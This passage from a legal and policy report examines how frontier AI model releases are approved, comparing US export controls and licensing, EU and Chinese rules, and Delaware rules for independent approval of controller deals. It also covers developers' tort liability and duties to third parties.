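Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the letter's legal basis is uncertain. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, but the letter's restrictions covered nearly all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision establishes that using a model over the internet is an export.

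Export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that the rules apply anyway because a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of answers and training another model on them. According to the essay, this possibility is probably not enough, because the rules exclude some software from the same provision even though experts can reconstruct its source code.

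Rozenshtein finds the order more plausible, at least if some of the model's answers count as controlled technology themselves. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. In a letter about the order published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), a group of House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies, and what evidence it had of military use. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

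### The restricted start of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had made such a request to an American AI company before a model's release.

OpenAI agreed, and opened the model to a small group the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group consisted of around 20 companies and that the government had approved each one's participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Sam Altman's complaint supports Axios' account. He did not object to extensive safety testing, but disliked "the idea of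 the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

No export order or other legal command required the restriction. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a rival to withdraw its best model, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

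The government wanted time to build its system for testing new models. DW reports that officials worried about models finding software weaknesses that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, as below the Critical level for cyber abilities and better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at carrying out complete attacks. An internal signer applying OpenAI's thresholds could therefore have approved a full release, while the government wanted a slower one.

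The restricted period lasted about two weeks, by De Mooy's count, before the public launch. OpenAI had told users from the start that it didn't want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

### Licensing without known requirements

Dean Ball, a former White House official who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, gave the sharpest criticism of these interventions in *What Should Be Done*, a post on Hyperdimensional. He has a tie to OpenAI and opens the post by stating that it doesn't represent the company's official or unofficial views. His argument favours OpenAI's commercial interests, although he also criticises the treatment of Anthropic.

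Ball argued that the executive order created a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the officials who grant licences, knew how to get one. He expected the officials to keep refusing as long as they had no standard. He doubted that they could write a good one soon, because few of them had experience with frontier AI. The government's testing centre had lost a new director within days of hiring him.

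Delay is expensive for developers, who recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball also thinks delay can reduce safety, because companies improve safeguards by watching how many people use their models. If officials choose a hundred favoured organisations to receive access, the most powerful institutions get the most powerful AI. Ball still thinks the government had reason to worry. He regards catastrophic risk from AI as real and criticises officials who had earlier dismissed it.

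His prediction of repeated refusals was too pessimistic. Fable 5 returned on 1 July and GPT-5.6 reached the public that month, both before the government had finished its framework. But officials allowed both releases without a published standard, which supports his main complaint.

De Mooy accepts security review before release and asks what would make it fair. She lists five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. The table shows how they apply to the events of 2026.

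| De Mooy's question | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | No published threshold; the letter named two models | No published threshold | A classified test of cyber abilities; the NSA director decides |
| How long can review last, and what happens then? | 18 days of controls, ended by negotiation | About two weeks, with no published deadline | Up to 30 days; nothing on extensions or expiry |
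| Who gets access, and why? | More than 100 US institutions for Mythos 5; no published criteria | Around 20 companies at first; no published criteria | Developers and officials choose partners together; no criteria in the order |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | In court; the letter gave few reasons | No formal decision to challenge | No enforceable rights under the order |
| What does the public learn? | Mostly what Anthropic and the press published | Mostly what OpenAI and the press published | No duty to report to the public |

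Most of these gaps would be easy to fill without revealing secrets. For decades, officials have published technical limits in export rules, such as the strength of encryption, while keeping their assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI. She would also require written reasons, an appeal to another authority and yearly statistics on reviews and their outcomes.

Her proposal on time limits is more debatable. She would let the developer release the model after the deadline unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. This replaces required approval with a veto, so a missed deadline could let a dangerous model through. Without such a rule, however, an overworked agency could delay a safe model indefinitely. American drug law uses both approaches. A company may generally start human trials 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but it may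 not sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could similarly let a limited deployment begin unless the government objects, but require approval for general release, especially of downloadable weights.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator power to intervene but does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, but can release the model without waiting for a response. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

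The Commission can demand documents and test the model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers resemble a veto, and they work better for hosted models than for open-weight ones, since a recall wouldn't remove copies people already downloaded.

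China comes closer to requiring government approval. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the Chinese public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, a public chatbot needs this registration before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

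Many of the services included in those numbers are ordinary commercial products rather than frontier models. But the numbers show that a state can require registration before launch and still allow hundreds of products onto the market.

However, the Chinese rules are a poor model for preventing catastrophes. Much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot says, including whether it refuses politically forbidden questions. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they largely don't cover internal deployment. They illustrate how officials can use any government approval requirement to control information as well as to prevent harm.

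### Constitutional limits on licensing

That danger is central to the American constitutional debate. The president can't create a general licensing system alone because, as De Mooy points out, an executive order can impose new mandatory rules only under powers that Congress has already granted. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the process if the government is going to decide when frontier models can operate.

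A law from Congress would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before someone may speak or publish. Opponents of licensing argue that model weights are a kind of published code, that a model's answers are information, and that users have a right to receive that information.

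The closest precedents are court cases about encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but recognised that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does.

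Supporters of licensing rely on that second point. Programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of model weights that way. A regulator that blocks a model because it can break into hospital computers is objecting to an ability, not an opinion. Courts often apply a less demanding test to such rules. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, on national security grounds, a law that threatened to shut down a platform used by 170 million Americans. The legal status of AI output is also unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

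If courts treat a model as speech, the design of the licensing process becomes crucial. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proving that the film was unprotected. Later decisions also rejected licensing laws that gave officials unlimited discretion. Under those rules, an unpublished framework with no right of appeal would be hard to defend. A process with De Mooy's time limits, written reasons and appeals would be much easier to defend.

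The burden of proof would be a bigger problem for a full approval scheme. A safety case requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough to release, whereas *Freedman* would require the government to justify stopping it. The conflict is sharpest for open-weight models, because their release can't be reversed but also has a stronger claim to constitutional protection. Posting weights for anyone to download looks more like publishing than selling access to a service does.

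## How company law uses independent approval to protect minority shareholders

In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, a controlling shareholder who makes a deal with the company normally has to prove in court that the deal was fair. If people with no stake in the controller's side approved the deal first, the court may instead require whoever objects to prove it was unfair, or may not examine the price at all. A controller can still close a deal without this approval, but then risks an expensive trial.

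### A buyout at $80 a share

Suppose a company has 10 million shares, each worth $100. A controlling shareholder owns 6 million of them, and the public owns the other 4 million. The controller proposes a merger in which the public must sell for $80 a share. The minority would receive $320 million for shares worth $400 million, and the controller would gain the $80 million difference.

Minority shareholders can't refuse to sell, because a merger binds everyone once enough shareholders vote for it, and the controller has 60% of the votes. The controller would vote yes at $80, $60 or $40, so its vote is no evidence that the price is fair. The board's approval may be little better as evidence, since the controller elected the directors and can replace them. A well-informed minority shareholder would reject $80 and accept $105, so that person's vote is evidence of whether the price is fair.

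A ban on deals between companies and their controllers would block some deals that benefit both sides. If full ownership let the controller cut costs and raised the value of each share to $120, a buyout at $110 would leave everyone better off. Li (2022) similarly argues in *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation* that deals between companies in the same business group can make up for markets that work badly. A judge can't easily set the right price either, because in real life nobody knows that the shares are worth exactly $100.

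### How approval came to restore deference

When a shareholder claims that directors breached their fiduciary duty in an ordinary decision, such as opening a factory that later lost money, Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule. The courts presume that the directors acted faithfully and don't second-guess the decision, so most such lawsuits end early.

The presumption makes no sense when a controller is on both sides of a deal. A controller also owes a duty of loyalty when it uses its control. In such deals, courts apply a much stricter test called entire fairness, which requires the defendants to prove that both the price and the process were fair. In the example, the controller would have to justify its valuation and show that somebody had bargained for the minority. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) traces this rule to *Weinberger v.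 UOP* (1983), in which a parent company bought out the minority in its subsidiary. The judges in *Weinberger* found no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties.

The entire fairness test depends heavily on the facts, so judges can rarely dismiss a case before the parties have exchanged evidence. Even a controller that paid a fair price could face years of litigation. Lawyers who planned these deals therefore looked for ways to imitate bargaining between unrelated parties, and settled on two protections. The first is a special committee of directors with no interest in the deal, who negotiate for the minority. The second is a requirement that a majority of the disinterested shareholders vote for the deal before it goes ahead.

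At first, neither protection had much effect in court. In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), the court held that an informed minority vote only shifted the burden of proof, so objecting shareholders had to show the deal was unfair. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems, Inc.* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court gave the same effect to approval by an independent committee, provided the committee worked properly.

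Quimbee's *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems, Inc*, a case summary, describes how Alcatel, which owned 43.3% of Lynch, tried to buy the rest. The committee rejected three offers, but recommended the third after all when it learned that Alcatel was ready to go directly to the shareholders with a lower price. Because the committee's approval was defective, Alcatel kept the burden of proving that the merger was fair. Alcatel still won, and Quimbee's *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Sys., Inc. (Lynch II)* reports that the lower court found the merger entirely fair. A defective approval means that the court has to examine the price itself, but it doesn't prove that the price was bad.

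*Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), usually called *MFW*, gave controllers a much bigger reward for using both protections. If an independent committee of directors and the public shareholders both approved a buyout, and it met certain conditions, the court would return to the business judgment rule, and the defendants could get a lawsuit dismissed early. The two protections make up for each other's weaknesses. Directors can study confidential plans and bargain over the price, but they may be too friendly with the controller. Public shareholders are more independent, but they can only accept or reject the deal the committee has negotiated.

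Under *MFW*, the controller also had to accept both protections at the start. Otherwise it could use them to bargain over the price, for instance by agreeing to a minority vote only if the committee accepted $85.

These cases all concerned buyouts, but a controller can also enrich itself by selling the company an overpriced building or lending it money on bad terms. In *Match Group* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the *MFW* conditions to any deal in which the controller stood on both sides and received a benefit that the other shareholders didn't share. A controller that used only one protection could shift the burden of proof but couldn't regain the protection of the business judgment rule. The court also required every member of the committee to be independent.

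### The 2025 amendment

This strict regime lasted less than a year. In March 2025, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025) rewrote section 144 of the state's company law. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many saw the change as an effort to keep companies that were considering leaving Delaware after recent court decisions.

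Most deals with a controller now need approval from only a disinterested committee or the disinterested shareholders to prevent a court from blocking the deal or awarding damages for a breach of fiduciary duty. A going-private deal, in which the controller removes all the public shareholders, still needs approval from both. The $80 buyout is a going-private deal.

| Approval obtained | Any deal with a controller under *Match* | Going-private deal since 2025 | Other deal with a controller since 2025 |
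|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | The controller must prove fairness | The deal is protected only if it is fair | The deal is protected only if it is fair |
| Committee or minority vote | The objecting shareholders must prove unfairness | The deal is protected only if it is fair | The deal is protected |
| Both | The business judgment rule applies | The deal is protected | The deal is protected |

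The protections are also easier to satisfy than before. The controller no longer has to accept them at the start, and Weil's *Delaware Enacts Conflict Transaction Safe Harbors and Curbs Stockholder Inspection Rights* (2025) points out that the committee's approval can count even if not all its members are disinterested. The board must conclude that they all are, but if a court later finds that one of three members had close ties to the controller, the approval still counts as long as the other two agreed.

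The statute also changed the vote that *MFW* called for, from a majority of the minority shareholders to a majority of the votes they cast. If the owners of 3 million of the 4 million public shares voted on the $80 offer, just over 1.5 million votes would now be enough to approve it, whereas a majority of all the public shares would take just over 2 million.

The statute also defines a controller more narrowly. Someone who neither owns a majority of the votes nor has the right to choose most of the board counts as a controller only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have real managerial power. *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) considers a founder who owns 28% but controls the company through long relationships with its directors and managers. He falls outside the definition, so the new protection for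 controllers doesn't cover him, and it is hard to tell which rules would apply if he tried to buy out the other shareholders.

#### *Rutledge v. Clearway*

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, challenged the amendment six weeks after the governor signed it. Clearway had agreed to buy an asset connected with a wind project in Idaho from its own majority shareholder for $107 million, and eventually paid $117 million. A committee had approved the purchase, but the minority shareholders had not voted on it. The committee's approval could defeat the lawsuit under the amendment, whereas under *Match* it could at most have shifted the burden of proof.

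Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally deprived the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, of the power to grant remedies. He also objected that the amendment applied to past deals, unless somebody had sued over them by 17 February 2025.

The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. The decision was unanimous, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026). The judges reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these cases, though under different standards. They thought it "highly questionable" that the change had taken any established right from Rutledge, who could still sue, and held that even if it had, the legislature had acted for a legitimate purpose. They did not decide whether Clearway had overpaid or whether its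 committee met the statute's conditions.

### What makes the approval meaningful

The Delaware cases and the statute contain five conditions that separate a real approval from a formality:

1. Independence. The approver must have no significant stake in the deal and no close tie to anyone who has. The statute counts family, financial, professional and employment relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's judgement.
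2. Their own advisers. *MFW* required that the committee be free to choose its advisers. A committee that relied on the controller's bankers might never learn that the shares were worth $100. The statute doesn't mention advisers, though a committee that approved a huge deal without any could have trouble showing that it had avoided gross negligence.
3. Full information. Committee members must know the important facts, including what the controller stands to gain, and shareholders must cast an informed vote.
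4. Power to refuse. The board must give the committee authority to reject the deal, and to negotiate it or oversee the negotiation. A committee that can only comment on the price is an adviser.
5. No coercion. Approvers must be able to refuse without fear that the controller will punish them or the other shareholders. Alcatel's threat of a lower offer made refusal costly for the people the committee was supposed to protect.

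The conditions depend on one another. Lynch's committee was independent enough to refuse three times, but that was of little use once the controller could threaten something worse. Similarly, Delaware judges used to assume that every minority vote on a controller's buyout involved some coercion, because shareholders might accept $80 for fear that the controller would cut dividends if they refused.

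### Evidence from Israel and India

The effect of approval is hard to measure in Delaware because controllers choose when to propose a deal and whether to offer the minority a vote. A controller with a good offer may be more willing to hold a vote, so better prices in deals with votes wouldn't prove that the vote had improved them. Israel and India made minority approval compulsory, which gives researchers a better test.

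#### Executive pay in Israel

*The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2019) studies a 2011 reform in Israel, where many controlling shareholders employ themselves or their relatives as executives and can take money from the company through inflated pay. Before the reform, pay above a low limit needed only a third of the minority shareholders' votes, and the approval never expired. Such pay now needs a majority of those votes, and shareholders must renew the approval every three years.

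The researchers collected 16,880 annual pay records from 554 companies on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange for 2008 to 2015. They compared executives from the controller's side with other executives, whose pay didn't need the new approval. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect of the reform = change in controller executives' pay − change in other executives' pay

It removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as inflation or a recession. The calculation used the logarithm of pay, compared each executive's pay with their own pay in other years, and in some versions adjusted for the company's size and profitability.

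Executives from the controller's side earned 13% to 17% less than they would have without the reform. Their median pay hardly changed in absolute terms, but some took large cuts. The controller of a supermarket chain halved his bonus to win the vote and ended up with 26% less pay. Of 773 approvals under the new rule, 280 (36%) came with a pay cut, about twice the rate for other kinds of approval.

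Some executives gave up their pay or their jobs. The share of controller executives who dropped off their company's list of highest-paid people each year rose from about 6% before the reform to between 9% and 12% afterwards. The additional departures tended to follow a missed deadline for approval. About 50 executives stayed in their posts for little or no pay.

Fried and colleagues found no sign that companies had raised other executives' pay to make the controller's pay look reasonable, which would have made the comparison misleading. The average pay of other executives rose by only 2%, while the average Israeli wage rose by 12%. They also found no sign that controllers had switched to other ways of extracting money, although their data on other deals covered only 108 companies. The companies' value didn't detectably increase, but executive pay is probably too small a share of most companies'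 costs for this to be strong evidence against the reform.

The three-year deadline seems to have mattered as much as the vote. Under the old rule, a controller who expected to lose a vote could keep the existing pay indefinitely by not asking for more. Once approval expired every three years, the controller had to win a new vote to keep the pay.

#### Related-party deals in India

After suspicious dealings with related parties helped expose a fraud at the technology company Satyam, India required minority shareholders to approve a wider range of deals. Since the 2013 reform, listed companies have needed shareholder approval before any large deal with a related party, such as another company owned by the same family. Shareholders with ties to the related party can't vote.

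Li examined 348 resolutions from the first two years. More than a quarter of the votes went against 9.77% of them (about 34), compared with only 0.56% of the companies' other resolutions. For much of that period, a deal needed at least 75% of the votes, so this much opposition could block it. Even if a deal passes, heavy opposition can embarrass a controlling family, and the prospect of it may discourage a bad proposal.

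Li then compared companies that the rule was likely to affect strongly with companies it was likely to affect less. Related-party deals fell in the first group relative to the second. Share prices rose when the rule became more likely to pass, and companies' related-party deals became more closely associated with higher profits afterwards. Both results suggest that the vote mostly discouraged harmful deals, rather than leading shareholders to block useful ones, which would be the company-law version of a wrong refusal. However, investors' expectations and a correlation with profits are only indirect evidence.

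### Directors chosen by the controller

The Israeli and Indian studies support minority votes much more strongly than they support committees. Critics doubt that directors will often refuse the controller who chose them. Fried and colleagues consider independent directors insufficient protection, partly because the controller usually appoints them. A director who blocks the buyout at $80 may not be on the board next year, and other controllers may hesitate to appoint someone known for refusing.

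Delaware's amendment makes this objection harder to raise in court. Under the new section 144, a controller's nomination or election of a director is not enough to show a conflict of interest. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, a court must presume that the director is disinterested unless "substantial and particularized facts" show otherwise. A director can therefore count as disinterested even though the controller could remove them at the next election, whereas an independent approver could not be removed this way.

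But a committee that rarely refuses isn't necessarily weak. Controllers who expect a refusal may improve their offer or never make it, much as the Israeli controllers cut their own pay before the vote. Committees can also do things that thousands of scattered shareholders can't, such as read confidential forecasts and negotiate an offer up from $80 to $95. *MFW* therefore had good reason to require both a committee and a minority vote. Outside going-private deals, though, a Delaware controller can now choose a committee and avoid the minority vote, even though the evidence for the vote is stronger.

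### What approval settles

If both protections had worked properly and the minority had still accepted $80, a shareholder who believed the shares were worth $100 could no longer win damages for a breach of fiduciary duty. Approval would show that people who stood to lose from a low price, or directors acting for them, had understood the offer and been free to refuse it. Delaware law treats that as enough reason to end the dispute, even though it doesn't prove that $80 was the right price.

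The dispute is among shareholders of the same company, who all have votes, whereas people outside the company have no shares or votes. The loss is also easy to express in money, which in the example is $20 a share, or $80 million in total. If a court finds that the approval was defective and the price unfair, it can order the controller to pay the difference.

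## What developers owe to third parties and why shareholder rules do not carry over

People outside an AI company have no vote on its releases, but they can sue it if a release injures them. Tort law compensates people for wrongful harm even if they never dealt with whoever caused it, so someone who has never used a model can have a claim against its developer. That claim usually arises only after the harm has happened.

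### What an injured outsider can claim

The most general claim an injured third party can bring is negligence. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Companies generally owe this duty to people they could foresee injuring. Reasonable care is what a sensible developer would have done, given how likely and serious the harm was and how much it would have cost to prevent, so it doesn't require preventing every accident.

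A victim can also claim that a product was defective. In the United States, someone injured by a manufacturing flaw doesn't have to prove carelessness, but someone injured by a bad design usually has to show that the company could reasonably have made the product safer. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove.

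*AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) reviews how courts have handled harm from AI and other algorithms. Judges have looked at how the company designed the system, what it warned people about and how much control it kept, rather than whether the AI system itself did wrong. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information from its chatbot, while a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over ChatGPT's output. In *Garcia*, the chatbot case that also raised the free speech question, the judge accepted that releasing the chatbot could create a duty of care towards a boy who later killed himself, and the case then settled.

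In *Benavides v. Tesla*, one of the cases Petrin cites, a Florida jury found Tesla partly to blame for a crash in which a car using its driver-assistance system killed a woman standing beside the road. She was a third party in the strict sense because she had not bought the car or agreed to its terms of use.

Petrin concludes that existing law is mostly adequate, with two narrow gaps. The first is when a company takes reasonable care but still causes a harm that nobody could foresee. The second is when an offence requires intent or knowledge that no person at the company had. He opposes applying strict liability (liability without fault) to all AI because the risks vary so much between uses, but he would accept it for some specific uses.

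Petrin's conclusion is convincing for harms like those in his cases, where the victim knew which system was involved and the company could pay, but much less so for a catastrophe. Someone who used a model to help make a pathogen might also have used textbooks and other models, and the victims might never find out which ones. The developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. Petrin acknowledges that victims already struggle to prove claims about opaque systems built by several companies.

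Directors and officers can also be personally liable to outsiders, but generally only if they committed or directed the wrong themselves. An executive who told staff to hide a dangerous test result would face a much greater risk of liability than a director who voted for the release after reading an honest report.

Petrin expects personal fault to matter less as AI takes over more of companies' decisions, and would rather hold the company as a whole responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead want a named person to answer for each release. A law could do both, by making the company pay the victims and letting a regulator disqualify that person if they lied. Victims need the company's money more than an executive's, since few individuals could pay for even a moderate disaster.

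### The duty to oversee safety

Directors also have a duty to oversee the company's legal and safety risks, but they owe it to the company and its shareholders. Delaware's Court of Chancery set out the modern version in *Caremark* (1996), after a healthcare company had paid heavily for breaking the law. Poor oversight alone does not breach the duty, but directors do breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

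In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Contaminated ice cream had killed three people, and the company had to recall its products and raise emergency money on terms that hurt its shareholders. The board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, the most important risk for a company that makes only food. The court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed.

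The Boeing case shows who benefits from such lawsuits. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let shareholders sue the directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety. The judge acknowledged the suffering of the passengers and their families, but explained that under company law, Boeing and its shareholders were victims too. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The families had to seek compensation separately.

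These were derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages. The duty of oversight can still protect outsiders, because a board that monitors safety to avoid lawsuits may prevent deaths. But it protects them only to the extent that the company has its own reasons to avoid the harm.

The duty is probably getting stricter for AI developers. Petrin thinks courts may apply *Marchand* to AI where it is central to a company's business, as it is for every frontier developer. After a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design, John Coates of Harvard asked what their boards would do with that finding. Petrin argues that directors can't safely ignore harms that have already led to successful lawsuits. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's directors would also find it hard to claim that they had no warning about their agents.

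However, the duty mainly concerns obeying the law and responding to known dangers. Delaware courts have usually treated a lawful risk that turns out badly as a business decision. California's SB 53 matters because once a developer is legally required to follow its safety framework, its directors must make some effort to ensure that it does. They still don't have to reject a release that complies with a weak framework.

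### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors have broader duties than those of ordinary corporations. Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects, but it doesn't rank these. Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and they have no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have made the same decision.

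People at risk from a model are clearly among those the company affects. But under section 365, directors owe them no duty merely because the company affects them, and under section 367, only shareholders can sue over the balancing. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares.

Employees have much the same problem under the company laws of other countries. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines how far directors in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and India can consider employees when introducing AI, and describes employees' ability to enforce directors' duties as "exceptionally limited". Employees at least know who they are and can organise, which the future victims of an AI accident can't do.

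The public benefit form is still useful to a board that wants to be careful. If shareholders object when directors refuse a profitable release, the directors can point to their duty to consider other people. The law therefore protects directors well if they refuse a release, but puts little pressure on them to refuse.

### OpenAI's exception for safety and security

OpenAI has agreed to a stricter rule. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) describes a charter provision that requires directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding any safety or security issue. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule covers every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role.

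OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people, "benefits all of humanity". On safety and security, its directors can't weigh a risk to the public against the company's revenue. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain treats this priority as essential but regrets that it doesn't clearly cover other conflicts between profit and the mission, such as lobbying.

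But the rule doesn't require directors to choose the safest option. A director could sincerely believe that humanity would benefit from an earlier release because the model would speed up medical research. The rule excludes investors' profits from the decision but leaves directors to weigh the benefits to users against the harm to others.

The attorneys general also required the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its corporate charter. In it, the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. According to Not For Private Gain, this promise is not legally binding because it is not in the corporate charter.

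#### Who can enforce it

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can both take OpenAI to court. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that in OpenAI's case these people are "all of humanity". That gives future victims a representative, but only Delaware's voters elect her, so people in Kenya or Brazil couldn't vote her out if she refused their request to act.

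Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Proving this would be hard, because directors who had thought about profit could say they had considered only the mission. It therefore recommends that the committee record its reasons when it decides.

By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission rule because of the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The incidents are evidence of poor safety decisions, but they don't show that directors made those decisions for profit.

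Shareholders may be able to enforce the rule too. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI*, with Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, suggests that holders of at least 2% could bring a derivative suit if the company ignored safety for profit. A 2% stake was worth about $10 billion when OpenAI restructured. If the limits in section 367 apply to such a suit, a stock market listing would cut the minimum holding to $2 million. Safety advocates could then buy enough shares to sue.

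The foundation can enforce the rule without a court by replacing the company's directors. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that other shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months with a two-thirds vote. Investors could use this power against directors who blocked a profitable model. This would be difficult while the foundation kept the 26% stake it had in October 2025, because about 90% of the other votes would have to favour the dismissal if every share carried one vote.

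A person injured by an OpenAI model has no place on this list. They would have to bring an ordinary tort claim.

### A worked example

Suppose a company will earn $2 billion from releasing a model. There is a 1% chance that the model will cause $500 billion of harm to other people, but the company could pay at most $100 billion before it ran out of money. Its expected result, in billions of dollars, is

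2 − (1% × 100) = 1

so it expects to gain $1 billion. If the victims' losses count in full, the result is

2 − (1% × 500) = −3

and the company and the victims together expect to lose $3 billion. The compensation doesn't change the total, since it only moves money from one to the other.

Now suppose the model is also worth $4 billion to its users, beyond what they pay for it. The total becomes

2 + 4 − (1% × 500) = 1

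which is a gain of $1 billion. An approver who counted only the $5 billion of expected harm would refuse a release that is worthwhile overall. The table also shows the highest probability of disaster at which each way of counting would favour a release.

| What the decision-maker counts | Expected result at 1% risk | Favours release if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| The company's profit and what it could pay | +$1 billion | 2% |
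| The company's profit and all the harm | −$3 billion | 0.4% |
| Profit, harm and benefit to users | +$1 billion | 1.2% |
| Harm and benefit to users, but not profit | −$1 billion | 0.8% |
| Harm only | −$5 billion | Never |

The fourth row is one reading of OpenAI's mission rule. It would reject this release even though the total, including profit, is positive. So although a rule that ignores shareholders' money stops directors from putting that money first, it can also be too strict.

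Between 1.2% and 2%, the company would want to release the model even though people as a whole would lose. At 1.5%, the company expects to gain $0.5 billion while people as a whole expect to lose $1.5 billion. An approver acting for third parties is most useful in this range. In practice, it would be hard to tell 1% from 1.5%, and a small error in the estimate could reverse the decision.

The company also has too little reason to make the model safer. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and halves the risk to 0.5%. The company's expected gain falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, because it pays the whole cost but saves only $0.5 billion in expected compensation. But the total gain for everyone rises from $1 billion to $2.5 billion. The best decision would be to approve the release on condition that the company adds the safeguard.

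A release can still be unfair when its total benefits exceed its total harms. Without the safeguard, the victims' expected loss is $4 billion after compensation, while the company and its users gain $5 billion. If the disaster happened, the victims would receive only 20 cents for each dollar of harm. Someone who might die in it has reason to object to the release.

### How third parties differ from minority shareholders

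A developer that releases a high-risk AI system can gain at other people's expense, as the controller does in the $80 buyout. But third parties are in a very different position from the shareholders, so the company law rules that protect shareholders do not carry over.

| | Minority shareholders | Third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The company can identify them on a set date | Mostly unknown until the harm happens |
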